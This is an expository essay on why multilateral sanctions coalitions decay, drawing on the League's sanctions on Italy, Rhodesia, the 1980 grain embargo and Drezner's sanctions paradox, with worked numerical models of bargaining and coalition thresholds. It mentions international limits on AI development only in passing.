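# How long multilateral sanctions last, why sanctions coalitions decay, and what this implies for enforcing limits on AI development

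## What a sanctions coalition is and how it can decay

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or aid that governments impose on another state for political ends. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) takes a standard definition from Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors, who describe sanctions as the "deliberate, government-inspired withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations". Sanctions differ from ordinary trade policy, such as a tariff that protects an industry or raises revenue, because their purpose is to punish another government or make it change its conduct.

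States often impose sanctions together, and these coalitions often break up before the target meets their demands. An international limit on AI development would face the same problem if it relied on sanctions against states that ignored it, because several governments would have to keep up costly restrictions for as long as the limit was meant to last.

### Senders, targets and coalitions

A sender is a state or organisation that threatens or imposes sanctions, and the target is the state that faces them. When several states act together, one of them has usually started the sanctions. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) calls that state the primary sender and the states that join it secondary senders. For example, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter restricted American grain sales to the Soviet Union, and Canada, Australia,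 Argentina and the European Community then pledged to limit their own sales. The United States was the primary sender, the other exporters were secondary senders, and the Soviet Union was the target.

The grain exporters acted without a mandate from any international organisation, which makes them an ad hoc coalition. Institutionalised cooperation means joint sanctions that an international organisation has called for or enforces, such as those the United Nations Security Council ordered against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The term refers only to the source of the mandate, so members may still disobey it.

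### Success, damage, duration and durability

Discussions of whether sanctions "work" tend to confuse four things. Success is how far the target does what the sender demanded. Economic damage is the trade, credit or output the target loses. Duration is the time from the start of a sanctions episode to its formal end. Durability is a coalition's ability to keep its sanctions in force and to enforce them.

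Sanctions can easily damage a target's economy without achieving their goal. Wallensteen (2000), in *A Century of Economic Sanctions*, treats economic disruption only as a means, and observes that governments whose sanctions have missed their goal often praise how well they imposed them instead. He also rejects the idea that sanctions become more effective just by lasting longer, since the target's economy adapts and comes to depend less on the sender. His example is Rhodesia, the British colony whose white minority government under Ian Smith declared independence in 1965. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, expected Smith to capitulate within "weeks", but Smith held on for 14 years. One case can't establish how duration and success are related in general, but this one does show that an embargo may last a long time because it is failing.

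To see the differences, suppose that five states ban the sale of machine tools to a neighbour and demand that it withdraw its troops from a disputed valley. This could turn out in at least four ways.

| Course of events | Duration | Damage | Durability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper ban: after a year customs officers in two of the five states stop checking cargoes; the law stays on the books; the troops stay | 15 years | Slight after the first year | Low | No |
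| Siege: all five states stop every shipment, year after year; the troops stay | 15 years | Heavy | High | No |
| Settlement: all five states stop every shipment; the troops leave and the ban ends | 4 months | Heavy | High | Yes |
| Collapse: two states resume sales and the others give up; the troops stay | 4 months | Slight | Low | No |

Someone who knew only the dates of sanctions would group those that ended in a settlement with those that collapsed, and a ban that existed only on paper with a siege. Duration is by far the easiest of the four measures to record, so any study that uses the length of sanctions as a sign of their strength risks confusing these cases.

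### Three forms of decay

Coalition decay is the loss of members, measures or enforcement before the coalition has achieved its aim. In the simplest case, members leave. Drezner recounts that within days of the grain exporters' pledge, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and the Argentine agriculture minister announced that his country would not take part in the embargo.

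Members can also stay in the coalition but narrow the measures by raising a quota, removing goods from a list or granting exemptions. After seeing Argentina profit, Australia and then Canada began selling more grain to the Soviet Union. Drezner defines backsliding as any sender government's open reversal of sanctions it had agreed to, so the term covers both Argentina's exit and the loosening by Australia and Canada.

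In the remaining form of decay, members let enforcement lapse while the law stays in place. Mansfield (1995), in *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions*, gives the example of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. A member unhappy with COCOM could stay in it and weaken the controls by policing its own exporters less strictly. This kind of decay happens without an announcement or a specific date, and it doesn't show up in a list of members.

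A lapse in enforcement differs from sanctions busting, which is trade with the target that defeats the sanctions. Smugglers may bust sanctions that a government is trying hard to enforce. In Yugoslavia, smuggling was a problem from the start, even though enforcement improved over time. The Security Council imposed a general trade ban in May 1992 and conceded six months later that it was not working. According to one report that Drezner cites, more than a thousand loaded trucks crossed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. Even Albania, which had no sympathy for the Serbs, could not close its border. The Council responded by sending customs inspectors to Macedonia, setting up a maritime exclusion zone and freezing Serbian assets. These steps tightened the ban, but oil still got through.

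Still, one kind of decay can lead to another. Drezner argues that heavy smuggling strengthens people outside the state's control, which gives a government a reason to legalise the trade and collect the benefit itself. He also borrows the idea of contagion from the political scientist Lisa Martin. Each member gains more from taking part when many others do, so a single departure makes staying less valuable for the rest. A coalition may therefore look strong at first even though each member's commitment is very weak.

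### Italy in 1935

Early hopes for sanctions came out of the First World War. Wallensteen writes that many people believed the Allied blockade had broken Germany's home front while its armies remained undefeated. The founders of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, gave economic sanctions an important place in the League's Covenant.

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. League members found it guilty of breaking the Covenant by fifty votes to one, with Albania, Austria and Hungary abstaining, and sanctions took effect on 18 November, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. Under the measures in the Irish Statute Book's *Proposals Adopted by the Co-ordination Committee*, members were to stop selling arms to Italy, lending to it, buying its goods, and exporting listed goods to it, including mules, camels, rubber, tin and nickel.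 Another proposal addressed what would now be considered the problem of durability by asking members to buy from one another what they had bought from Italy, and to negotiate with any participating state that had lost markets.

Neither oil nor coal was on the list. Brandon University's *Collective failure* gives several reasons for the omission of oil. An oil embargo might have provoked an Italian attack on League members, and France wanted to keep its informal military alliance with Italy. The United States, which did not belong to the League, produced two thirds of the world's oil, and American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. Papers Past's *Oil Embargo*, a news dispatch, reports that the League's Committee of Eighteen postponed an oil embargo indefinitely on 19 December. According to a chronology at the online archive ibiblio, League experts reported in February 1936 that an oil embargo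 with American help would become effective in three to three and a half months, and Britain came out in favour of an embargo on 2 March. Five days later German troops entered the Rhineland, and European governments faced another crisis.

Sanctions damaged Italy's economy but did not prevent its conquest of Ethiopia. Addis Ababa fell on 5 May, and the League's co-ordinating committee lifted sanctions from 15 July. According to a press report of the committee's meeting in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the participating countries had cut their imports from Italy by half, and Italy had lost an estimated half of its gold reserve.

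The sanctions against Italy in 1935 lacked their most important measure from the first day, and keeping the ban on mules and tin in place for longer would not have closed that gap. Iacoviello reads the episode as one in which the coalition lost its resolve and its members gave up enforcement. That is a fair account of how the sanctions ended, but the episode is at least as much an example of a coalition that was incomplete from the start.

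### Galtung on Rhodesia

Thirty years later, *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (Galtung, 1967) did the most of any study to give this pessimism a theory. It drew on personal observation and informal interviews from January 1966, about two months after Smith's declaration of independence. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, spoke mainly to Rhodesian businessmen and to politicians from other African countries. He argued against what he called the "naive theory" of sanctions, the idea that enough economic pain produces political compliance.

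Rhodesia looked to Galtung more like a country rallying. Shops in Salisbury, the capital, displayed posters of men in uniform tightening their belts. Observers estimated the white opposition at around 20,000 people, mostly journalists, bankers, industrialists, lawyers and teachers. Galtung thought that sanctions had lowered their standing and raised that of farmers, who would feed the country through a siege. The physical pressure was also weaker than it appeared from London. Oil met only 27 per cent of Rhodesia's energy needs, and domestic coal and hydroelectric power supplied the rest. A Johannesburg newspaper reported that cars were bringing in about 150,000 litres of petrol a day from South Africa and Mozambique, roughly half of normal consumption.

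Galtung also reproduced some of Wallensteen's early estimates of how fully various countries and territories were applying sanctions on exports. The figure was zero for South Africa, Malawi, the Congo and the Portuguese territories, 30 per cent for Zambia, 45 for the United States, 60 for France and 70 for West Germany. Governments held back for different reasons. South Africa and Portugal were ideological allies of the Smith government and feared being the next target. Rhodesia's African neighbours opposed Smith, but their economies were too exposed, and the large Western powers had commercial interests to protect. Galtung saw that a skilful target could exploit this mix of motives. The estimates date from the coalition's first weeks, so they show that it was incomplete early on but not whether it later eroded.

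Galtung admitted that it might seem preposterous to write about the effects of sanctions that were still under way. The Security Council made the sanctions on Rhodesia mandatory in 1966, and they lasted until the end of 1979, when the Lancaster House agreement settled the country's future. His interviews are good evidence of how a target society reacts in the first months, but he could not learn from them how the sanctions would end.

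### Why famous cases mislead

Failures such as Italy are memorable partly because sanctions had to be imposed. The League had earlier succeeded with threats alone, though few people remember those episodes. In 1921, according to the New Statesman, the threat of a blockade turned back a Yugoslav incursion into Albania, and in 1925 a similar warning to Greece helped to stop a border war with Bulgaria. When a threat works, no sanctions follow, so a history of imposed sanctions leaves the case out. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from those left out. The effect may be large. Iacoviello reports a success rate of about one third for imposed sanctions in the best-known historical collection, and of more than half in work that also counts explicit threats.

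The choice of period also affects conclusions about sanctions. In a 2026 reassessment of Galtung's article, Schneider, a political scientist at the University of Konstanz, compared the effectiveness of sanctions from 1949 to 2023 and concluded that their limited success during the Cold War may partly explain Galtung's pessimism. Small samples also make success rates unreliable. An early study by Wallensteen found two successes among ten cases of comprehensive trade sanctions, so reclassifying one case would change the success rate by ten percentage points.

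### The puzzle about cooperation

Even pessimists about sanctions mostly agreed that they would work better with more senders. Walentek's *Instrumental or Symbolic?* lists Galtung among the early scholars who considered cooperation necessary for success. The economic argument is that a target that loses one supplier turns to another. Trade theory suggests that, for a good with close substitutes, a sender needs more than half of the productive capacity to shift the target's terms of trade, and hardly any state has that much alone. There was also a moral argument that a lone sender looks like a bully, while a broad coalition seems to express the judgement of international society.

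Governments acted on these arguments and put a lot of money and time into seeking UN sanctions. Drezner mentions that the first Bush administration forgave large debts to win and enforce UN sanctions on Iraq, and that the Clinton administration spent more than a year trying to persuade the Security Council to sanction North Korea.

The data did not show that cooperation among senders makes sanctions more likely to succeed. Most of the tests used HSE, the collection of sanctions episodes that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott compiled. By 2000, repeated analyses of it had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one, and at least four studies concluded that the successful episodes were those with the least cooperation. This was so even though cooperating senders accounted for much more of the target's trade. In the 110 episodes that Drezner tabulated, the senders' combined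 share of that trade was 56 per cent where cooperation was significant and 18 per cent where there was none.

Several explanations are possible. Governments may build coalitions only in the hardest disputes, where any sanctions would probably fail. A demand that many states can agree on may be too rigid to bargain over. Or the target may expect the coalition to decay and decide to wait. In that last case, durability matters for more than limiting the goods that slip through, because the expectation of decay can make sanctions fail before any member abandons them.

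The puzzle may also have come partly from the data. Walentek notes that later work on a much larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), found multilateral sanctions more effective on average than unilateral ones.

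## The sanctions paradox: why rivals sanction often and gain little

Sanctions may have looked weak to early scholars partly because most of the cases they studied were between enemies. The political scientist Daniel Drezner made this argument in the article *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) and the book *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999). He holds that governments readily sanction rivals but gain little, and that they hesitate to sanction allies but win large concessions when they do. He attributes both patterns to conflict expectations, his term for how much future conflict the sender and the target each expect with the other.

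Drezner begins with two American disputes of the early 1990s. The UN sanctions on Iraq met every condition that scholars thought sanctions needed to succeed. Iraq lost about half of its pre-war gross national product, all its major trading partners cooperated, and the threat of military force was clear. Yet Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a coalition army drove it out. Against Israel, the United States acted alone, delaying and then refusing $10 billion in loan guarantees while demanding that Israel stop building new settlements in the West Bank and Gaza. Israel agreed to the American terms in August 1992.

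The Israeli case is more complicated than this summary suggests. Yitzhak Shamir's government refused to give way on the settlements and lost the election of June 1992, partly because of that refusal. Israel, an ally, conceded only under the next government, led by Yitzhak Rabin.

### How the model works

In the chapter *A model of economic coercion*, Drezner treats each government as a single rational actor. He assumes that governments which expect frequent disputes with each other care more about who gains from the current one. Since rivals expect more disputes than allies do, he uses alignment as a rough measure of how much conflict governments expect.

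The sender moves first and either does nothing or threatens sanctions unless the target meets a demand. The target then yields or stands firm. If it stands firm, the sender must back down or impose sanctions. Imposing them produces a deadlock, in which both sides lose trade and the target keeps its policy.

If each government looked only at these losses, the outcome would depend on how much each would lose from deadlock. Governments that expect more disputes have two further concerns. One is relative gains, because a concession such as a military base or a stake in a pipeline gives the sender something it can use in the next dispute. The other is reputation, because yielding makes the target look easier to push around and the sender look tougher. Neither concern matters much to a government that expects few disputes.

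A simplified version with invented numbers shows how both halves of the paradox arise. Let *s* be the sender's loss from deadlock and *t* the target's. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that each government gives to the other side's gains and losses because it expects future conflict. A government with a weight of 0.8 counts a loss of 10 by the other side as a gain of 8 for itself.

If the sender backs down, neither side gains or loses. Deadlock is worth −*s* + *wt* to the sender, so the sender will carry out its threat only if *wt* is greater than *s*. As *w* rises, the sender becomes willing to impose sanctions that cost it more, which is why rivals sanction readily.

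If the target makes a concession of size *c*, it loses *c* directly and a further *wc* because the sender gains the same amount, where *w* is the weight the target puts on the sender's gains and losses. If it stands firm, it loses *t*, less the *ws* it gains from valuing the sender's own loss of *s*. The target therefore yields only if *c*(1 + *w*) is no more than *t* − *ws*, so the largest concession it will make is (*t* − *ws*)/(1 + *w*). This amount shrinks as *w* rises, which is why rivals concede little.

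Suppose a government demands fishing rights worth 60 from its neighbour and threatens to close the border. Closing the border would cost the neighbour 100 and the government 10.

| | Allies (*w* = 0.2) | Rivals (*w* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of deadlock to the sender | −10 + 20 = 10 | −10 + 80 = 70 |
| Target's loss if it yields | 60 × 1.2 = 72 | 60 × 1.8 = 108 |
| Target's loss if it stands firm | 100 − 2 = 98 | 100 − 8 = 92 |
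| Target's best reply | Yield | Stand firm |
| Largest concession the target would make | About 82 | About 51 |

In both columns, the threat is credible and the fish and the border are the same. Only the weight on the future, *w*, differs, and the target's best reply changes once *w* passes about 0.57.

Now suppose that closing the border would cost the sender 60 instead of 10. Deadlock with an ally is then worth −40, so the sender makes no threat. But deadlock with a rival is still worth 20, so the sender makes one, although it can win at most about 29. These results match Drezner's predictions. When sanctions hurt the target far more than the sender, allies make significant concessions and rivals make moderate ones. When the gap in costs is small, senders don't threaten allies and win only minor concessions from rivals.

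### Why imposed sanctions are the hard cases

In the example, the rival would have given up fishing rights worth 51. A sender that could divide the rights should ask for that much and get it, and neither side would have to close the border. Drezner (2003) explains in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that this holds generally if demands are divisible and both sides know each other's preferences. Either the sender makes no threat or the target yields to it, so sanctions never begin.

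Since governments do impose sanctions, at least one of those conditions must often fail. Drezner argues that some demands are all or nothing, and that two states which expect further conflict can't trust each other to treat a concession as final. Other theorists point to uncertainty, because a sender may not know whether the target will yield, and the target has a reason to look tougher than it is. All these models predict that a target which would rather yield than suffer sanctions will usually yield to the threat, so the sanctions governments do impose fall mainly on targets that were never likely to give in.

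The selection effect is therefore serious for any study that uses only imposed sanctions. Only five of the 116 episodes in the HSE collection ended at the threat stage, and HSE codes four of them as complete successes.

To find more threats, Drezner looked at disputes in which the United States had demanded lower trade barriers, better labour standards or stronger environmental rules. American law in these fields requires officials to announce threats formally, so the threats leave a record. Other scholars had already collected 195 cases and judged whether the target made significant concessions.

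| American demand | Disputes that ended at the threat | Significant concessions | Disputes with imposed sanctions | Significant concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The difference between 67 and 42 per cent is statistically significant, but it overstates the advantage of threats because the 67 per cent leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. Of all 195 threats, 90 (46 per cent) produced significant concessions before sanctions began, so a threat was only slightly more likely to work than an imposed sanction. Better evidence for the selection effect is that 90 of the 115 successes came before the sender imposed anything, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would have missed more than three quarters of them.

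It is also unclear how closely these cases resemble disputes over war and territory. Drezner argues that the bargaining is similar, because most demands in HSE were modest too and several studies had found that military threats did not make sanctions more successful. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't show that the effect is equally large in security disputes. Drezner concedes that selection may also work in the other direction, since a sender that expects to fail may never make a threat.

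### Drezner's tests

Two older explanations competed with the model. According to the domestic politics explanation, governments impose sanctions because voters want them to do something, and the target's population then rallies behind its leaders, as Galtung had described in Rhodesia. According to the signalling explanation, sanctions succeed only when they warn of something worse, such as an invasion. In Haiti in 1994, for example, the military rulers gave way after American negotiators told them the 82nd Airborne Division was on its way.

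*Statistical tests* (Drezner, 1999) uses HSE to compare the three explanations. It finds strong support for Drezner's own explanation of when senders threaten sanctions and how much targets concede. Signalling did not explain the size of concessions, and a threat of military force had no significant effect by itself. Domestic politics did not explain when sanctions began, but it did somewhat better at explaining how they ended.

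HSE's compilers admit that it probably omits many sanctions between smaller powers, and some that major powers imposed quietly for modest goals. Drezner expects allies to use this kind of quiet pressure, so the dataset has the least coverage of the cases he most needs. Most of the episodes also come from the Cold War, when the division into two blocs may have shaped the results. Drezner acknowledges this, and adds that alignment is a poor guide for states that are neither allies nor long-standing rivals.

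The break-up of the Soviet Union offered a better test because Russia had economic power over fourteen newly independent states and made similar demands of them. The chapter *Evaluating the evidence* (Drezner, 1999) counts 39 Russian attempts to coerce these states in their first five years of independence. Most concerned military bases, former Soviet assets, treaty membership, the treatment of ethnic Russians, or stakes in strategic industries.

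Russia coerced its adversaries more often than its allies, and at greater cost to itself, but its allies conceded far more. Because 39 cases are few for ordinary statistics, Drezner also used Boolean analysis, which identifies the combinations of present and absent conditions that go with a given outcome. He found that Russia won significant concessions when, and only when, the target expected little conflict and Russia made no military threat. Drezner acknowledges that with this method a single misjudged case can change the answer. He also had to judge how adversarial each relationship was, and a researcher who knows the outcome may be tempted to label the less clear cases to match it.

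The Russian cases also suggest why successes between allies are easy to miss. President Boris Yeltsin announced economic pressure on Ukraine on national television. Russia said much less about its pressure on Belarus and the Central Asian states, which worked better, and those governments seldom complained in public. A later list from the Institute for International Economics, the home of HSE, contains only five cases of Russian sanctions from the period in which Drezner found 39 uses or threats. Russia succeeded in 40 per cent of the five cases and 59 per cent of the 39, but five cases are too few to draw much from that difference.

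Drezner last compares South Korea and North Korea, both of which tried to develop nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s the United States quietly threatened its ally South Korea with sanctions, and South Korea gave way. In the early 1990s North Korea stood to lose roughly as much by refusing, but it would not accept all the American demands without compensation, and the United States eventually offered inducements. North Korea's fear of future disputes explains this well, though two cases can't separate the effect of that fear from the effects of the countries' other differences. An ally that defies its protector may also put the alliance at risk, a potential loss from deadlock that trade figures don't include.

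### Russia's neighbours a decade later

Drezner had fitted his model to events he already knew, so the following decade was a fairer test. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, applied the model to Russia's dealings with the same neighbours in the 2000s. Russia still used economic pressure extensively, but with considerably less effect than in the 1990s. The model still helped explain events, though its predictions were less accurate.

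Hillebrand and Bervoets tentatively suggest that Russia's neighbours learned from its early victories to find other trading partners and energy sources. In the fishing example, suppose that the ally finds new customers and its cost of a closed border falls from 100 to 40. Deadlock is then worth −10 + 8 = −2 to the sender, so its threat is no longer credible, even though its relationship with the ally hasn't changed.

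This points to a gap in the model, which treats costs and expectations of conflict as fixed before the game begins. Coercion can change both. A government that repeatedly pressures its friends gives them a reason to depend on it less, and perhaps to see it as a rival.

### Do senders and targets watch each other?

Morgan and Kobayashi's *Talking to the Hand* (2021) poses a more basic challenge. It tests the assumption behind most game theory on sanctions that each side bases its choices partly on what it expects the other to do. Its predictions come from a 1999 model by Morgan and Anne Miers, and its data come from TIES, which records both threatened and imposed sanctions between 1945 and 2005.

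In the Morgan and Miers game, the sender doesn't know whether the target is weak and will comply once sanctions begin, or tough and will hold out. A weak target therefore has a reason to bluff. Every weak target would bluff if the sender never imposed sanctions, and none would if it always did. So the sender imposes sanctions just often enough to leave a weak target indifferent between bluffing and yielding.

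Let *V* be the value to the target of keeping its policy, and *K* the harm a short spell of sanctions would do to it. The target is indifferent between giving in and resisting when the sender imposes sanctions with probability *V*/(*V* + *K*). If *V* is 30 and *K* is 10, that probability is three quarters. If *K* rises to 90, it falls to one quarter. So the sender should impose sanctions less often when they would hurt the target more. A target that resists a very painful threat has given good evidence that it is tough, and sanctions on a tough target are a waste.

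Similarly, a weak target should bluff more often when sanctions would cost the sender a lot, and less often when the sender cares strongly about the issue. Threats should therefore work best when sanctions would cost the sender little and it cares strongly about the issue.

Morgan and Kobayashi tested these ideas on 625 sanctions threats. Targets yielded, wholly or in part, to 134. Senders carried out 285 of the 491 threats that failed, and 93 of those sanctions succeeded. The selection effect still appears in these figures, since 134 of the 227 successes came at the threat stage.

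The tests gave much less support to the reasoning behind the effect. Senders were more likely to impose sanctions when they expected them to be costly for the target, the opposite of what the model predicts. Threats were less likely to succeed on issues that Morgan and Kobayashi counted as important to the sender, which also contradicts the model. Threats did fail more often when sanctions would be costly for the sender, as predicted, but this result lost statistical significance when they added control variables. None of their tests of what happened after the sender imposed sanctions gave the model stable support.

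Their measures are rough. They class costs only as high or low, and they count an issue as important to the sender if it concerns military action, territory or the supply of weapons. Rivals clash over these issues more than allies do, so the poor record of threats on them may be what Drezner would expect rather than evidence against strategic behaviour in general.

One of their control variables, the similarity of two states' alliances, bears more directly on the paradox and is close to Drezner's own measure of conflict expectations. States with similar alliances were less likely to threaten each other, as Drezner predicts. But threats between them were no more likely to succeed, and imposed sanctions were less likely to. Perhaps the allies who were willing to concede had already done so too quietly for TIES to record. Morgan and Kobayashi did not set out to interpret this variable, and the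 result does not refute Drezner. But it supports only his claim about when states sanction, so his claim about what they gain rests mainly on his own evidence.

Morgan and Kobayashi think standard models misrepresent what sanctions cost. A government can't stop trade by itself. It passes a law, and companies then obey it, evade it or find other business. If a law ends trade worth $3 million a year, the loss is whatever companies spend on adjusting, most of it early on, rather than $3 million every year until the law is repealed. Once a target's companies have adjusted and signed new contracts, lifting the sanctions offers the target little relief, so it has little reason to concede. If the sender enforces the law poorly, there may be hardly any cost to begin with. Morgan and Kobayashi proposed this explanation after their predictions had failed and have not tested it directly, though they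 cite earlier findings that targets that give in to imposed sanctions do so within months.

### Long deadlocks and divided senders

Both accounts imply that some sanctions will last a very long time without achieving anything. In Drezner's model, the disputes that get past the threat stage are mostly between rivals, over demands that neither side can split. The rival sender in the fishing example values deadlock at 70, so it has no reason to lift its sanctions, and the target would still rather bear its losses than give up the fishing rights. When Drezner described Iraq's case, the country had been under UN sanctions for eight years and had conceded only when military threats accompanied them.

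The accounts differ on what would end such an episode. If expectations of conflict keep sanctions going, better relations between the two governments should help end them. Survival analyses, which study how long episodes last, have tested whether prior relations affect their length. If Morgan and Kobayashi are right, the pressure fades within months whatever the relationship, and the sanctions may remain simply because the sender loses little by keeping them.

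The selection effect also distorts figures for average duration. An average that covers only imposed sanctions leaves out the quickest successes, so it overstates how long economic coercion usually takes.

The model explains much less about coalitions, because it treats the sender as one actor with one set of costs and one view of the target. Members of a coalition differ on both. Suppose two governments close their borders to the same target, which loses 100. The primary sender is the target's rival, so it puts a weight of 0.8 on the target's loss, and it loses 10 itself. Its partner is on good terms with the target, so it uses a weight of 0.2, and it loses 60. Deadlock is worth 70 to the primary sender and −40 to its partner. The primary sender would be willing to continue for decades, while the partner would do better to reopen its border.

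The primary sender could also threaten its partner, and the model is useful here because the partner is usually an ally. American laws have punished foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya, and many companies complied because the American market mattered more to them. But their home governments, most of them US allies, saw this as an attack on their sovereignty and turned it into a dispute between states. A trade war with Europe or Canada would have cost the United States a great deal, and Drezner expects a sender to back down from an ally in that situation. The Clinton administration did so when it agreed with the European Union not to implement the Helms–Burton Act, a US law on trade with Cuba.

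The model also leaves out how coalition members share costs, whether they can pay one another to stay, and who checks that each is enforcing the ban. Drezner examined these questions in his separate work on sanctions coalitions.

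## Models of why coalitions form and break

A government that wants partners in its sanctions has to bargain with the target over the demand, and with other governments over who will stop which trade, for how long and in return for what. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin, the political scientist from whom Drezner took the idea of contagion, studied the bargaining among governments that impose sanctions. She argued that multilateral sanctions are often coercive in origin as well as purpose, because one government has used persuasion, threats and promises to bring the others in.

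### Who would act alone

How hard it is to build a coalition depends on which governments would impose sanctions even without partners. If all of them would, they only have to settle the details. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) treats the usual case as one in which a single government would act alone and the rest would not. That government, which Martin calls the "leading sender", organises the sanctions, and the others have an incentive to free ride by keeping their trade while it bears the cost.

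Governments may also all prefer joint sanctions to none but be unwilling to act alone, so each waits for another to start. Martin points out that a dataset of imposed sanctions omits these cases. Almost every recorded coalition has a leader, perhaps partly because groups of states without one failed to organise.

### How a primary sender wins partners

In Martin's account, the primary sender links sanctions to something else the partner cares about, such as aid or trade. It can threaten to take away a benefit or promise a side payment, but either works only if the partner believes it.

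Suppose a partner would lose 20 by joining the sanctions, and the primary sender threatens to cancel a loan worth 30 to the partner unless it joins. The primary sender would itself lose 10 in contracts if it cancelled the loan. Once the partner has refused, the primary sender gains nothing by cancelling, so the partner expects it to back down and does not join. Now suppose the primary sender would lose 15 in standing, at home and abroad, if it dropped a threat it had made in public. It would then lose less by cancelling the loan than by backing down, so the partner believes the threat and joins, and the primary sender never has to carry it out.

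Political scientists call this loss of standing an audience cost. A promise of a side payment is credible only if the audience cost of breaking it is larger than the payment. If the primary sender promises 25 and the partner joins, the primary sender would save 25 by not paying, so its audience cost must be more than 25.

According to Martin, the primary sender can raise audience costs by choosing sanctions that visibly hurt its own economy or by working through an international institution, which makes a broken commitment more conspicuous. In the 99 post-1945 cases she examined, sanctions that were costly to the primary sender went together with wide cooperation. But a government that accepts heavy losses probably also cares enough about the dispute to press its partners harder, and that pressure, rather than the losses, may explain the cooperation.

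Visible costs can also weaken a threat. In 1982, as Drezner recounts, the Reagan administration threatened its NATO allies with a trade war to make them sanction the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland. American losses from the sanctions were meant to impress foreign governments, but they also created opposition at home. Martin notes that American firms lobbied heavily for milder sanctions and that members of Congress introduced bills to end the unilateral American measures. She takes this as a sign that Congress would not have supported a trade war.

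### Contagion and thresholds

Martin's contagion effect should make each new partner easier to recruit than the last. We can work out the consequences with a simple model that gives each state a threshold, the number of other members it needs in order to stay. The example below has six states with the following thresholds.

| State | Others it needs in an ad hoc coalition | Others it needs as a member of an institution |
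|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 2 |
| F | 5 | 3 |

When all six are in the ad hoc coalition, each sees five others taking part, which is enough even for F. Then A leaves for reasons of its own, perhaps after an election. The remaining five each see only four others, so F leaves. The remaining four each see three others, so E leaves, and D, C and B follow in turn. The whole coalition collapses even though only A changed its mind about the target.

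Suppose that the six belong to an institution, and that membership lowers every positive threshold by two, to a minimum of zero. When A leaves, the other five still see four others each. F now needs only three, so nobody else leaves. But if A, B and C all left for their own reasons, D, E and F would each see only two others. That is fewer than F needs, so F would leave, and E and D would follow.

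The effect of a departure depends on who leaves. If F left the ad hoc coalition, the other five would stay, since none of them needs more than four partners, but A's departure would destroy it. The most dangerous departure in this line-up is therefore that of the most committed member, which will usually be the primary sender. In the grain embargo, however, the first to leave was Argentina, the most reluctant exporter. If thresholds explain why others followed, several exporters must each have needed nearly all the others, so that losing any one was enough to make them leave.

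The same thresholds can describe how a coalition forms. A starts alone, B joins when it sees A, C joins when it sees two others, and so on up to F. If B's threshold were 2 instead of 1, A would remain alone. But if A paid B to join anyway, C would see two members and join, and then D, E and F would follow. B would now see five others and would stay even if the payments stopped. An early payment to the right state can therefore lead to a large coalition, though nearly every member's commitment would depend on others taking part.

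A small difference at the start may therefore determine whether a sender ends up with five partners or none. In her statistical work, Martin could not predict the number of cooperating states precisely because each state's participation made others more likely to join. The ranges around her main estimates stretched down to a single state.

### Why cooperation might fail

Contagion explains how coalitions grow, but not why the larger coalitions in the early data did no better than lone senders. Drezner gets three possible explanations by separating bargaining over an agreement from enforcing it, a distinction he takes from James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*.

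Governments may seek partners mainly for their hardest disputes. In these disputes the target holds out for better terms, and the sender recruits others to make holding out more painful. Drezner's example is the sanctions the United States imposed on Iran in 1984. The United States won support from its NATO allies and Japan for denying Iran advanced military and nuclear technology. The sanctions were costly, but Iran would not change its foreign policy. If most coalitions are like this one, cooperation is correlated with failure but does not cause it.

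Alternatively, the terms that hold a coalition together may prevent a deal with the target. Governments with different interests need a demand they can all accept, and they often find one in a shared principle. After Iraq seized Kuwait, the United States worried about energy supplies, but it appealed to the UN on the ground that Iraq had violated Kuwait's sovereignty, which the Security Council could agree on. That principle also ruled out compromise, so when Iraq offered in late 1990 to leave all of Kuwait except two strategic islands, the coalition had to refuse, whatever the merits of the offer. Involving an international organisation should make this problem worse, since states often create organisations to promote such principles. A rigid demand can still succeed, as it did in South Africa, where most senders kept their sanctions until the government had dismantled every aspect of apartheid.

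Drezner favours the remaining explanation, that coalitions fail at enforcement, and reports that his statistical tests support it. All the senders share the political benefit of sanctions, but each bears its own losses and could profit by resuming trade. Firms may break the sanctions, or governments may backslide. Drezner considers backsliding the more serious danger and expects the pressure for it to grow with time. Industries that trade with the target complain first, then find allies among exporters who dislike any restriction on trade and people who oppose cooperating with the primary sender. The longer the target holds out, the easier it becomes to argue that the sanctions have failed.

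A target that expects a coalition to collapse has a reason to wait. Suppose the target values its policy at 30. A lone sender that will inflict losses of 4 a year for ten years imposes a total of 40, so the target gives in. An ad hoc coalition can inflict 10 a year, but the target expects it to collapse after two years and so expects to lose only 20 in total. It therefore waits. If an organisation held the same coalition together for ten years, the losses would total 100. Drezner predicts the same ranking, with institutionalised cooperation doing best and an ad hoc coalition doing worse than a sender acting alone.

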